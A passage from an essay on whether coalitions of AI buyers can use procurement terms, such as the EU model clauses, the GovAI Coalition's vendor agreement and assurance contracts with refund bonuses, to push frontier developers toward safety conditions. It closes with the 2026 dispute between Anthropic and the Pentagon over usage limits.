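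A city's internal rules affected whether its staff could block a purchase. An IT director whom the study calls Rebecca worked in a city that required an AI review before any purchase, and she rejected a product because the vendor wouldn't disclose its model's performance. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI had no power to stop a purchase, so departments bought products that had failed the city's own standards. A coalition of large organisations would have the same problem if department heads could ignore a commitment their chief executive had signed.

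Many of the cities were already borrowing from the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement, a legal addendum that a city can attach to its contract. Under the agreement, the vendor has to prepare a plan for AI incidents, remedy incidents when they occur, and give the city a way to monitor and audit the product's performance. Most cities planned to use only the terms that mattered most to them, which lets vendors negotiate away the rest with each city separately.

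It is unclear whether the coalition has changed what suppliers offer. Johnson and colleagues finished their interviews only three months after the coalition published its first templates. Kuehnert and colleagues studied a later period but looked at disclosures rather than contracts. Neither study reports a supplier that rewrote its standard terms because of the coalition.

A city that piggybacks on a weak contract gets weak terms, but piggybacking could also give it strong terms it might never have won by itself. The coalition now runs an AI Contract Hub with a company called Pavilion, which offers agencies contract templates and cooperative agreements, according to Andrews. If one large member negotiated a good safety clause there, hundreds of small members could use it without a lawyer.

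### The European model clauses

European public buyers have written a much fuller contract. Its clauses developed from ones that the city of Amsterdam drew up for buying algorithmic systems. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023) offered a draft that any public body in Europe could use. After the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission revised the clauses to match the Act. The network published one version for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or policing, and a lighter version for other AI, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

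If a city buys software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks and uses the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), its contract includes the following terms.

- **Risk (Article 2).** Before delivery, the supplier must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must test the software against thresholds set in advance, and must do so in the city's own environment if the city asks.
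- **Data (Article 3).** The data used to develop the software must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the supplier must check it for bias. If the records came mostly from one district, for example, the supplier would have to deal with the gap.
- **Documents, logs and oversight (Articles 4 to 7).** The supplier must hand over enough documentation for an outsider to assess the software. The software must keep automatic logs, and staff must be able to understand its results, overrule them and stop it.
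- **Accuracy and security (Article 8).** The software must reach a stated level of accuracy and withstand errors and attacks.
- **Continuing duties (Articles 9 to 14).** The supplier must keep the software compliant throughout the contract, run a quality management system, and correct faults as soon as it learns of them. An optional clause makes it help explain individual decisions to the people affected.
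- **Data rights (Articles 15 to 18).** The supplier may not use the city's data for other purposes unless the contract allows it. It must cover claims against the city for infringements of intellectual property, data protection or similar rights.
- **Publication and audit (Articles 19 and 20).** The city may audit the supplier once a year and whenever the software changes substantially. It may publish the conclusions. An optional clause lets it put the software's documentation in a public register.
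- **Costs (Article 21).** The supplier does all this work for no extra fee, unless the contract provides otherwise.

The audit clause is the strongest part. The supplier has to let auditors interview its staff and visit its premises, and must fix any fault they find by a reasonable deadline or be in default. The city chooses and pays any outside auditor, which avoids the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors.

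Other clauses leave difficult judgments to the supplier or the city. Under Article 2, the supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The city has to fill in the required accuracy, so it must decide how many honest claimants the software may wrongly flag. Some American cities would find this hard. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for statistical measures of accuracy but didn't know which values were good enough.

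Article 3 is written for cases where the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the training data. A company that builds fraud software on a frontier developer's model probably lacks that access. It must describe that model in its documentation, but it can't promise much about data it has never seen. The city and the supplier would have to weaken the clause, or the supplier would have to get a similar promise from the developer. If enough public buyers insisted on the clause, their suppliers would have a reason to band together and bargain with the developers.

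The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document rather than its official position. Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* calls the 2025 update minor and says the accompanying commentary gives buyers little help in applying the clauses. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* adds that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small town that presents all 21 articles to a large developer may just get the developer's standard terms back, but a group of buyers that agreed to insist on the same five articles might do better.

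### Federal testing in the United States

The US government could press developers harder than any city. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, agreed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to improve how agencies evaluate AI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GSA says the agreement supports USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to AI.

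CAISI will help agencies measure performance, security and functionality in the work their staff do, according to NIST. The two bodies also plan guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments", which here means testing before an agency starts using a model. Sample condition (c) instead requires outside testing before release. By the time an agency tests a model, the developer may have been selling it to other customers for months.

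GSA's stated aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. Neither body has announced that developers must change how they train or release models in order to sell to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring safety reviews for contracts. If the reviews covered the underlying model and the government refused models that failed, developers would face a firm-wide condition from one very large customer. So far, the government has used its purchasing power partly in the opposite direction, by seeking contract terms that allow "any lawful use" of a model.

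Federal agencies also answer to one president, who can change the policy quickly. The Biden administration's rules on how agencies use AI lasted about a year before the Trump administration revoked them. Independent buyers are harder to organise, but no single official can withdraw them all at once.

### Employers, hospitals and schools

Private buyers have joint requirements of their own. In 2021 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large employers that included Walmart, Nike and General Motors, published 55 questions for companies to ask vendors of hiring software. The questions are about bias, for example how a vendor tests whether its software treats men and women differently. Employers have a direct interest in the answers because unfair software could expose them to discrimination claims.

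The Coalition for Health AI has written a model card, a standard summary of what a medical AI product does, how well it works and what its known risks are. Hospitals can use the card to compare products. But the coalition includes technology companies as well as hospitals, so it is only partly a buyers' group.

School districts can share the privacy terms that one of them negotiates with a software company. The Student Data Privacy Consortium maintains a standard agreement that limits what a company may do with pupils' data. A company that signs it with one district can also sign an extra page offering the same terms to others, which then only have to accept. If 300 districts each needed ten hours to negotiate such an agreement, they would spend 3,000 hours in total. If one district negotiated it and the others each spent half an hour accepting it, the total would be about 160 hours.

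This approach would also work for sample condition (b), prompt notice of serious incidents. It would be less useful for securing a delayed release, because the first district to ask would still have to persuade the developer to accept the whole cost.

Private companies may also be borrowing contract terms from public buyers. In *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, Wall thinks the EU clauses are quickly becoming a guide to good practice in private AI contracts. This is one lawyer's opinion and doesn't show how many companies use the clauses. But a clause published by a public body is easier for a company's lawyers to defend than one they wrote themselves.

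### Consumers who cancel

Consumers have organised too. QuitGPT, a campaign that spread in early 2026, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, mainly over political donations by OpenAI's president and the company's work for the US government. It made no demands about how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

The number of people who pledge to join a campaign like this doesn't show its effect on revenue. Some of them never paid for ChatGPT, some will forget to cancel, and others would have left anyway. If a million people did cancel a $20 monthly subscription and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would lose $240 million in revenue, or about 0.5% of its annualised revenue at the end of November 2026. At the profit margin assumed earlier, its profit would fall by $120 million. Avoiding that loss would justify the $5 million incident notice, but not a condition that costs $500 million.

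A million consumers are also much harder to coordinate than 200 companies. They have no contract with one another, and nobody can negotiate for them or tell them all when to come back. If OpenAI made a concession, many might not hear about it, so the company couldn't be sure of regaining their business and would have less reason to make one.

### What these buyers ask for

Most of the requests are product-level conditions.

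| Buyers | What they ask for | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition | Facts about data, accuracy and bias | Product-level |
| GovAI Coalition | Incident plan, monitoring and audit | Product-level |
| EU public buyers | Logs, human oversight and audit | Product-level |
| EU public buyers | Suitable training data | Firm-wide, if all customers share the model |
| CAISI and GSA | Tests in federal workplaces | Product-level |
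| Data & Trust Alliance | Answers about bias in hiring software | Product-level |
| Coalition for Health AI | Summary of a product's performance and risks | Product-level |
| Student Data Privacy Consortium | Limits on the use of pupils' data | Product-level |

None of the public-sector arrangements described here makes a purchase depend on how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The FactSheet has no question about dangerous abilities or when a developer would halt training. The EU clauses cover safety, but only risks from the product's intended use or foreseeable misuse. They would not apply if a model caused harm during training, because no buyer would be using it yet. The private groups' documents in the table concern bias, medical performance and privacy instead.

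Buyers have so far organised around harms they would be held responsible for, which is understandable. A city that buys a faulty fraud detector will face complaints from residents and perhaps lawsuits. But if a developer skips a test for dangerous abilities, the city may never find out, and most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

The last question on the FactSheet comes closest to sample condition (a), a published safety framework. It invites vendors to share their "responsible AI strategy", and a link to any general policy is enough. Many of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues studied left it blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress. The GovAI Coalition could instead require each vendor to name the model its product is built on and link to the safety framework of that model's developer. Members could then agree not to buy when no such framework exists.

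The coalition may already be large enough to secure a cheap condition like this. If each of its 900 agencies spent $100,000 a year on products built on one developer's models, and half of that reached the developer, the developer would stand to lose $45 million a year. In the earlier example, persuading a developer to accept a condition that costs it $5 million takes $10 million of spending with no leakage and $50 million with 80% leakage. So the agencies could succeed if outsiders replaced only some of their purchases. But several frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, so the new rule would change little for them beyond making the frameworks harder to withdraw.

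## How can a coalition overcome free-riding?

An agency can join the GovAI Coalition at little risk because it can choose which clauses to use. A business that promises not to renew a contract takes a greater risk. It may hold back because it is willing to join but doubts that enough others will, which economists call an assurance problem. Or it may hold back because it expects the others to succeed without it and prefers that they bear the cost, which is free-riding.

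*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) distinguishes selfishness from doubt about whether others will contribute, using the example of a town that will flood unless its residents build a dike. Even if no resident would knowingly leave the work to their neighbours, they may all stay at home if none of them knows that the others feel the same way, because a half-built dike would not stop the flood. Buyers who care about AI safety could be stuck for the same reason, which would be easier to fix than selfishness.

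In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are worse than small ones at achieving shared goals unless something compels or rewards their members to contribute. In a large group, each member makes little difference, and the others may not notice who fails to contribute. A coalition of 1,000 customers that each spend $5 million would have this problem. The roughly 250 customers that each bring Anthropic at least $10 million could keep track of one another more easily.

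### Ten buyers and a threshold of six

Suppose ten similar businesses buy from one developer, which will accept a safety condition if at least six of them insist on it. Each of the ten gains 5 if the developer complies, whether or not it joined the coalition. Joining costs 2, for example in legal work and preparations to switch developers. The table shows one buyer's net gain, depending on how many of the other nine join.

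| What the buyer does | 0–4 others join | 5 others join | 6–9 others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Joins with an unconditional pledge | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Joins with an assurance contract | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Joins with an assurance contract and a bonus of 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With an unconditional pledge, a buyer gains by joining only if exactly five others join, because its signature then brings the total to the required six. If fewer join, the buyer loses 2. If more join, it could have had the full 5 without paying anything.

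A buyer can't count on being the decisive sixth member. If each of the other nine joins independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly five join is at most 26%, whatever that probability is. Signing is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the buyer on average, and it costs 2. Buyers who can't coordinate would all stay out, although six of them could have joined at a total cost of 12 and produced a total gain of 50 for all ten.

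An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no buyer could do better by changing only its own decision. Here it is stable for nobody to join. It is also stable for exactly six to join, but the buyers need some way to reach that outcome.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it. If fewer than six buyers sign, nobody owes anything, so a member of a failed coalition gets 0 instead of losing 2. The economist Earl Brubaker advocated the idea as early as 1975. In 1989 Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a version in which people choose how much to give and get it back if the total falls short. Many crowdfunding sites now work this way.

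The contract removes the risk of joining a failed coalition, but it doesn't give the first buyers a reason to sign. If nobody else has signed, a buyer gets 0 whether or not it signs, so even a small legal bill would make waiting the better choice. Failure is therefore still a stable outcome, and so is a coalition of exactly six.

Tabarrok proposed paying people who sign a pledge if it fails. He called this a dominant assurance contract, and later work calls the payment a refund bonus. With a bonus of 1, a buyer that expects the pledge to fail should sign to collect the bonus. Failure is then no longer stable, because any buyer that hasn't signed could gain by signing. If no buyer randomizes its choice, the only stable outcome is a coalition of exactly six, and nobody has to pay a bonus.

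The bonus doesn't determine which six buyers join. There are 210 possible groups of six, and each buyer would rather be one of the four outsiders, who gain 5 instead of 3. If the buyers can't agree on who joins, each might join with whatever probability makes joining and waiting equally attractive. If they do, the coalition reaches six members 54% of the time with a plain assurance contract and 65% of the time with a bonus of 1. A bonus of 3 would raise this to about 74%, but with a higher bonus, members would gain more from failure than from success.

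### Requiring everyone to sign

If the developer's compliance depends on all ten buyers, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing.

| What the buyer does | 0–8 others join | All 9 others join |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Joins without a bonus | 0 | 3 |
| Joins with a bonus of 1 | 1 | 3 |

The bonus makes joining each buyer's best choice whatever the others do. Without it, a buyer that expects two or more refusals gains nothing by signing, so expecting the coalition to fail can make it fail. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives a popular version of the argument, in which a donor pays $80 towards something worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if the others donate and collects the bonus if they don't. But the argument holds only if the project can't go ahead without him.

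A coalition that needs every buyer to sign can easily fail. If each buyer has an independent 5% chance of failing to sign, perhaps because its board is slow, all ten will sign about 60% of the time. With 100 buyers, all would sign only 0.6% of the time. A single buyer that gains only 1 from safer training would also block the coalition, because it would rationally refuse to pay 2 for it.

The rule also gives each buyer a veto that it can sell. The developer could stop the coalition by offering one member a discount worth slightly more than 3. With a threshold of six, one of the four outsiders could take that member's place.

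### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested these contracts with students playing for money. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students in groups of ten and gave them two minutes to fund a project that cost 300 experimental dollars. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own figure. They could pledge any amount at any time and see the running total. If the total fell short, they got their pledges back, plus a 20% bonus in some versions.

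| Terms | Projects funded | Average shortfall in failed projects | Average bonus cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | None |
| 20% bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% bonus on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered, because students who saw little cooperation in the first minute were less likely to pledge in the second. When the bonus covered all pledges, many students waited until the last seconds and some groups just missed the target. The early bonus avoided much of this delay. Its higher success rate than the bonus on all pledges could be due to chance, but it clearly cost less. With an early bonus of 10%, 49% of projects were funded, little better than with no bonus.

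Signing a pledge is a yes-or-no decision. The same economists tested this kind of decision in a later experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026). Owners chose whether to sell an asset, and the sales went ahead only if enough owners agreed. As in the ten-buyer example, those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a refund bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one.

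In another experiment by Cason and Zubrickas, refund bonuses also seemed to work when people had several projects to choose from. This would matter if rival coalitions invited the same AI buyers. However, most of this evidence comes from the people who developed the mechanism, and it involves students and small sums.

Refunds without a bonus may matter less than the theory suggests. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly and that almost all groups reached the threshold anyway. But contributions in that experiment produced some benefit even below the threshold. A buyer that demands a delayed release may get nothing if the coalition falls short, so it needs a refund more.

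### Letting each buyer set its own condition

A coalition could also let each buyer decide how many others must join before its own pledge binds. An organiser then finds the largest group whose conditions are all satisfied. Suppose six of the ten buyers will join if at least five others do, two will join if at least seven others do, and two refuse. The organiser can form a coalition of eight. If one of the buyers that required seven others withdraws, the other's condition fails too, but the remaining six can still go ahead.

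*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested conditional contributions with 195 people in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, each person could keep ten points or invest them in a project that gave every group member six points. In the last ten rounds, people who could set conditions contributed 93% of the time, compared with 60% for people who could only say yes or no. When some people gained nothing from the project and the others didn't know who they were, those who could gain contributed 81% and 53% of the time, respectively.

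*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) explains how a group can increase its contributions over time. If three people in a group of five already contribute, the other two can each offer to join only if everyone does. Neither takes a risk by making this offer, and once both have made it, all five contribute.

This result may not carry over to a coalition that gets only one attempt. In Reischmann's early rounds, contributions were similar under both methods, and the difference appeared as people learned. Buyers could get similar practice by submitting provisional offers, seeing the result and revising them before anyone signs. They would need to make the final round binding, or buyers might make early offers they don't intend to keep.

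### Why larger and more varied groups struggle

A larger group makes each signature less likely to be decisive. Suppose there are 100 buyers instead of ten, and the developer will comply if 60 join. The gains and costs are the same as before, and each buyer again joins with the probability that makes joining and waiting equally attractive. A plain assurance contract then succeeds less than 2% of the time, down from 54% with ten buyers. With a bonus of 1, the chance of success falls from 65% to about 43%.

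Real groups may do better than this because people talk and watch what others do. Cason and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of ten found it about as hard to provide a public good as groups of 40 or 100. But this is limited reassurance for an organiser who needs 1,000 companies, ten times the largest of those groups.

Overcoming free-riding also gets harder when buyers value safety differently and keep their valuations private. Tabarrok considers a large group whose members' valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The organiser earns the most money by asking about half of them to join, but the contract then succeeds only half the time. A coalition that cares more about success than profit could ask for less and succeed more often. If the valuations are close together, the organiser can safely ask nearly everyone to join.

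The post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the result above some minimum. Under Tabarrok's assumptions, it finds that profit grows only with the square root of the number of people, so four times as many people produce only twice the profit. This is because the organiser profits from people who know their own pledge is decisive, and a pledge is less likely to be decisive in a larger group.

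Doubt that the condition will work can be just as damaging. If a buyer sees only a 30% chance that outside testing will prevent the harm it fears, its expected gain falls from 5 to 1.5, less than the cost of joining. The refund bonus can't fix this. It might persuade the buyer to sign if the buyer expected the coalition to fail, but the buyer would lose 0.5 if the coalition succeeded. An organiser would do better to find a cheaper condition or produce evidence that the testing works.

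### Members' benefits, reputation and founders

Olson thought large groups needed "selective incentives", rewards that only members receive. In the ten-buyer example, a benefit worth 2.5 to each member would more than cover the cost of joining. Even a buyer that expected six others to join would gain 5.5 by joining and 5 by staying out. If members received the benefit whatever the developer did, all ten would have reason to join even without a refund bonus.

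A developer can't easily make its model safer only for coalition members, but members can share the cost of assessing that developer. Instead of each spending $50,000 on separate assessments, 200 customers could each pay $5,000 toward one thorough $1 million assessment. The coalition should still publish the main findings, for the reasons the garment audits showed, but members could get the detailed report and a chance to question the evaluators.

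Concern for their reputation may persuade some companies to join when these savings don't. A coalition could publish the names of companies that had joined and of large customers that had declined. However, few consumers know which model their bank uses, so a bank may have little to fear from being named as having declined. Employees and institutional investors may be better placed to ask why it hasn't joined.

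Public commitments can also reassure companies that want to cooperate but don't trust the others to cooperate. Cason and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to ask first the people who will certainly give, then show the list of donors to the undecided. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested a related idea by asking 3,000 Florida residents for donations to a new university centre. When the campaign started with more money already raised, more people gave, and they gave larger amounts.

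A few large founders could play this role for AI buyers, but they shouldn't commit unconditionally. If three of the ten buyers commit unconditionally, only three of the other seven need to join, but those seven have more reason to wait for one another. Under the same probability assumption as before, an assurance contract for the remaining buyers succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 54% without founders, and the founders pay even when it fails.

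Founders might do more good by paying for the refund bonus. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that offering a bonus shows confidence, because it costs little if the project is likely to succeed. A founder that risks $1 million on bonuses probably expects the coalition to reach its threshold.

When buyers differ in size, the threshold should depend on their spending. Suppose one of ten buyers accounts for 40% of their combined spending and the other nine for about 6.7% each. Six small buyers would satisfy a rule requiring six members, but they would account for only 40% of the spending, and the developer might ignore them. The large buyer and three small ones would satisfy a rule requiring 60% of the spending. However, a spending rule gives the large buyer more power to weaken the condition, since the others could reach 60% without it only if all nine joined.

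A buyer's commitment can also depend on total spending. In an experiment in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, people offered to contribute a certain amount if total contributions reached a certain level. When they knew how much the others valued the public good, almost 80% of the results were efficient, meaning nobody could have gained without someone else losing. An AI buyer might put $2 million of its spending at stake if the total reached $3 billion, and all $5 million if the total reached $5 billion.

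### A conditional pledge for AI buyers

Suppose a coalition wants sample condition (c), outside testing before release, and its lawyers are satisfied that members may lawfully agree to it. The pledge could become binding once members put $5 billion of yearly spending at stake, the amount needed in the earlier example with 80% leakage. Only spending that members would actually withdraw should count, so if organisers expect a fifth of the promised amount to fall through, they should set the trigger at $6.25 billion.

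Companies might have six months to sign, with a refund bonus only for those that sign in the first three. The organisers should publish the running total but could keep names private until the pledge binds, so that the developer can't pressure early members. Privacy would reduce the reputational benefit, so members should be able to choose to be named. Once the total reached $5 billion, the developer would have 90 days to accept the condition before members began to leave.

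Members can free-ride again once the pledge binds. If seven of the ten buyers have signed, one of them can quietly break its promise, save 2 and still benefit from the result. To deter this, the penalty has to be larger than the member's savings. For a $5 million customer that would spend $400,000 on switching, forfeiting a $500,000 deposit might be enough.

Crowdfunding sites already hold pledges in escrow, as Marginal Revolution's *Assurance Contracts* (2005) describes. That money pays for the project, but an AI buyer contributes by refusing to buy, so its deposit can only serve as a penalty for breaking its promise. Deposits from 1,000 buyers would tie up $500 million, and many companies might prefer a bank guarantee or a penalty that an arbitrator could order them to pay.

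The refund bonus should at least cover the cost of reviewing and signing the pledge. At $20,000 per company, a coalition that failed with nearly 1,000 members would owe almost $20 million. Some companies might sign only to collect the bonus. A reader commenting on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* warns that people who join a campaign for this reason could sabotage it to get paid. The coalition should therefore pay only companies that have proved their spending and posted a deposit or guarantee.

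The pledge should also release everyone automatically if it misses the trigger, if a year of refusing to buy has achieved nothing, or as soon as the developer complies. If members couldn't buy again after the developer complied, it would gain nothing by giving in. Jacobson and Spraggon found that refunds worked relatively poorly when people could choose afterwards whether to take them, which is a reason not to let each member decide when to leave.

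None of these terms protects members if enough companies sign and the developer still refuses. Members would then have to switch and might get nothing for it. If each member gains 3 when the developer complies and loses 4 when it doesn't, signing is worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below about 43%. A coalition should therefore ask first for something the developer is likely to grant.

### Proving that a member left

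A new contract with a rival proves that a company bought from the rival, but not that it stopped buying from the original developer. A notice of non-renewal is better evidence, though the company could sign a new contract through a subsidiary or keep using the same model through a cloud marketplace. Its employees might also pay for subscriptions with company cards, and other software it uses might have the model built in.

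An independent accountant could check payments to the developer, cloud bills and subsidiaries' accounts against the previous year's spending. To keep the promise, a customer that had spent $5 million might have to cut its total to less than $500,000 by an agreed date, which would leave some room for software it can't easily replace. The accountant should measure the starting amount before recruitment begins, so that companies can't inflate their importance by buying more just before they sign.

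The developer could confirm members' reported purchases, much as banks confirm balances for auditors, but it would have little reason to help a coalition punish disloyal members. Members could ask for a right to this confirmation when they negotiate their contracts. If the coalition refuses only a new model, checking is easier because bills for direct use often list each model separately.

Even accurate bills don't show why a company left a developer. A business that already planned to switch to a cheaper model could join the coalition, switch as planned and claim credit. The developer couldn't win that business back by improving its testing, so the business's spending shouldn't count towards the trigger. Each member could at least send the developer a notice that names the condition and promises to restore a stated amount of spending if the developer accepts it. A company leaving for a lower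 price would be reluctant to sign that promise, especially if breaking it meant losing its deposit.

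## What happens when outsiders buy what the coalition refuses?

A member can keep its promise, prove it to the accountant and still put no pressure on the developer, because another customer may buy what the member gave up. The earlier examples assumed a leakage rate of zero or 80%. The real rate depends largely on how easily suppliers can change the amount they sell.

### Deriving the leakage rate

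Suppose customers together buy Q units of AI service, and a coalition that buys a share s of them withdraws completely. Suppliers now have sQ unsold units, so the price falls by some fraction p. Outsiders then buy more and suppliers offer less, until the two changes add up to what the members gave up:

sQ = d(1 − s)pQ + epQ

The outsiders' price elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which their purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e, is the percentage by which suppliers cut their output when the price falls by 1%. The leakage rate r is the outsiders' extra purchases, d(1 − s)pQ, divided by the whole right-hand side. Since pQ cancels out,

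r = d(1 − s) / (e + d(1 − s))

The table uses a market of 100 units, a coalition that buys 20 of them (s = 0.2), and d = 1. The results are approximate because elasticities work best for small price changes.

| | Capacity nearly fixed (e = 0.1) | Supply adjusts freely (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 22% | 7% |
| Extra units outsiders buy | 17.8 | 5.7 |
| Units suppliers stop offering | 2.2 | 14.3 |
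| Leakage rate | 89% | 29% |

The formula is based on units, but a developer deciding whether to comply cares about revenue. If the price falls, it earns less on every unit, including those it would have sold anyway. With d = 1, outsiders buy more units but spend about the same in total, so suppliers lose nearly all of the members' spending even at 89% leakage.

A developer with a queue of customers doesn't have to cut its price, though. It can sell the members' units to whoever is waiting and lose almost nothing. The earlier examples fit this situation because they assumed that replacement customers pay the old price. A coalition that wants to reduce a developer's profits should therefore worry most about developers that limit how much their customers can use.

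### Is capacity nearly fixed?

Anthropic seems closer to the nearly fixed case for now, given its shortages of computing capacity and heavy spending on short-term compute in 2026. A company that pays a premium for extra capacity probably has customers waiting to use it. Anthropic must also pay for unused capacity under its long-term contracts with cloud companies, so losing customers wouldn't shrink its supply much.

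The short-term compute is an exception, because Anthropic could stop renting it if enough customers left. That would reduce leakage at Anthropic, but a rival could rent the same machines.

OpenAI may be closer to the other case. Its revenue has fallen short of its internal forecasts, so it may have unsold capacity that it had expected to sell. If so, it would struggle to replace lost customers without cutting prices.

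Leakage should also fall over time. Companies can't quickly build data centres or cancel nearly finished ones, but they can plan fewer if they expect demand to stay low. A five-year commitment might therefore affect supply more than a one-year refusal. A slump in demand would shorten the queue, as would more efficient models that serve more customers with the same chips.

### Other ways around a refusal

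Members' suppliers and staff may keep using the refused model. A bank might end a $5 million contract while its law firm and call centre spend an extra $2 million on the same developer's model to do the bank's work. Leakage would be 40% even before counting purchases by outsiders. The bank could require its contractors to follow the same rule, but checking them would cost money, and some would have other clients who want the model.

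Demand can also move to a developer with weaker practices. If a member switches from a developer that has outsiders test most of its models to one that has them test none, the coalition has helped pay for the behaviour it opposes. Members should therefore promise not to switch to any supplier that fails the same condition, although this makes it harder to leave a developer because they will have fewer suppliers to choose from.

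Open-weight models are a particular problem because anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own computers without paying the maker, so buyers have no contract to withhold. The maker also can't recall copies if someone later finds a dangerous flaw. A coalition could still refuse to use an open-weight model that no outsider had tested, but it would have little leverage over the model's maker.

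If the developer accepts a demand, the coalition keeps buying, so none of this happens unless the condition raises prices or slows a release. The condition in the worked example costs $500 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the May run rate. If Anthropic passed the whole cost on to customers, and each 1% price increase drove away 2% of sales, it would lose about $1 billion of business, perhaps to less careful rivals. Requiring prompt notice of incidents would hardly affect prices. A long halt could send many customers elsewhere, which is another reason to ask every major developer to meet the same condition.

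### Evidence from oil, shares, carbon and soy

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned most imports of Russian crude oil. Russia sold much of it to India and China instead. India had bought about 2% of its imported crude from Russia before the war, but by 2023 it was buying more than a third. Russia had to offer large discounts to sell this oil, so the ban reduced its income more than its exports.

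The evidence from fossil-fuel divestment is less encouraging. The finance researchers Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that when ethical investors sell a company's shares, its cost of raising money changes too little to affect what it builds, because other investors buy the shares at only a slightly lower price. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the boycott of companies with ties to apartheid South Africa also had little effect on share prices. But unlike an investor who sells existing shares, a customer that doesn't renew its contract reduces the company's revenue.

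Carbon leakage is a rise in one country's emissions caused by another country's cuts. In a 2012 comparison of economic models, Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford reported that leakage would cancel out 5% to 19% of the cuts. Helene Naegele and Aleksander Zaklan later found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad, although carbon prices were low in the years they studied and many factories received free permits. Leakage could happen faster with AI spending, because switching suppliers is much easier than moving a steelworks.

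The Brazilian soy traders' refusal to buy from newly cleared Amazon land worked better than most boycotts. Robert Heilmayr and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, though with a wide margin of error. The traders handled about 90% of Brazil's soy, which left few outsiders to sell to. With s = 0.9 and d = 1, the formula gives a leakage rate of only 50% even when supply is nearly fixed. Satellite monitoring and government enforcement also helped.

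### The Pentagon's demand

A very large buyer has pressed a frontier developer to accept fewer limits. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms of use banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

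On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that national security depends on it.

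Anthropic still refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military.

Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for classified work. According to TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have secured the same core limits that Anthropic had wanted, and asked the Pentagon to offer those terms to every AI company. In an internal memo that later leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreed safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted classified work without restrictions earlier that week, according to Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*.

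Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for AI surveillance. The Pentagon replied that elected officials, rather than a vendor, should decide how the military uses technology. In an internal memo, a Pentagon under secretary warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more carefully that a vendor's power to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor means no harm.

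This argument has some merit, because no army wants to discover a supplier's objections during a war. But the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon could also have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

### Two courts and two laws

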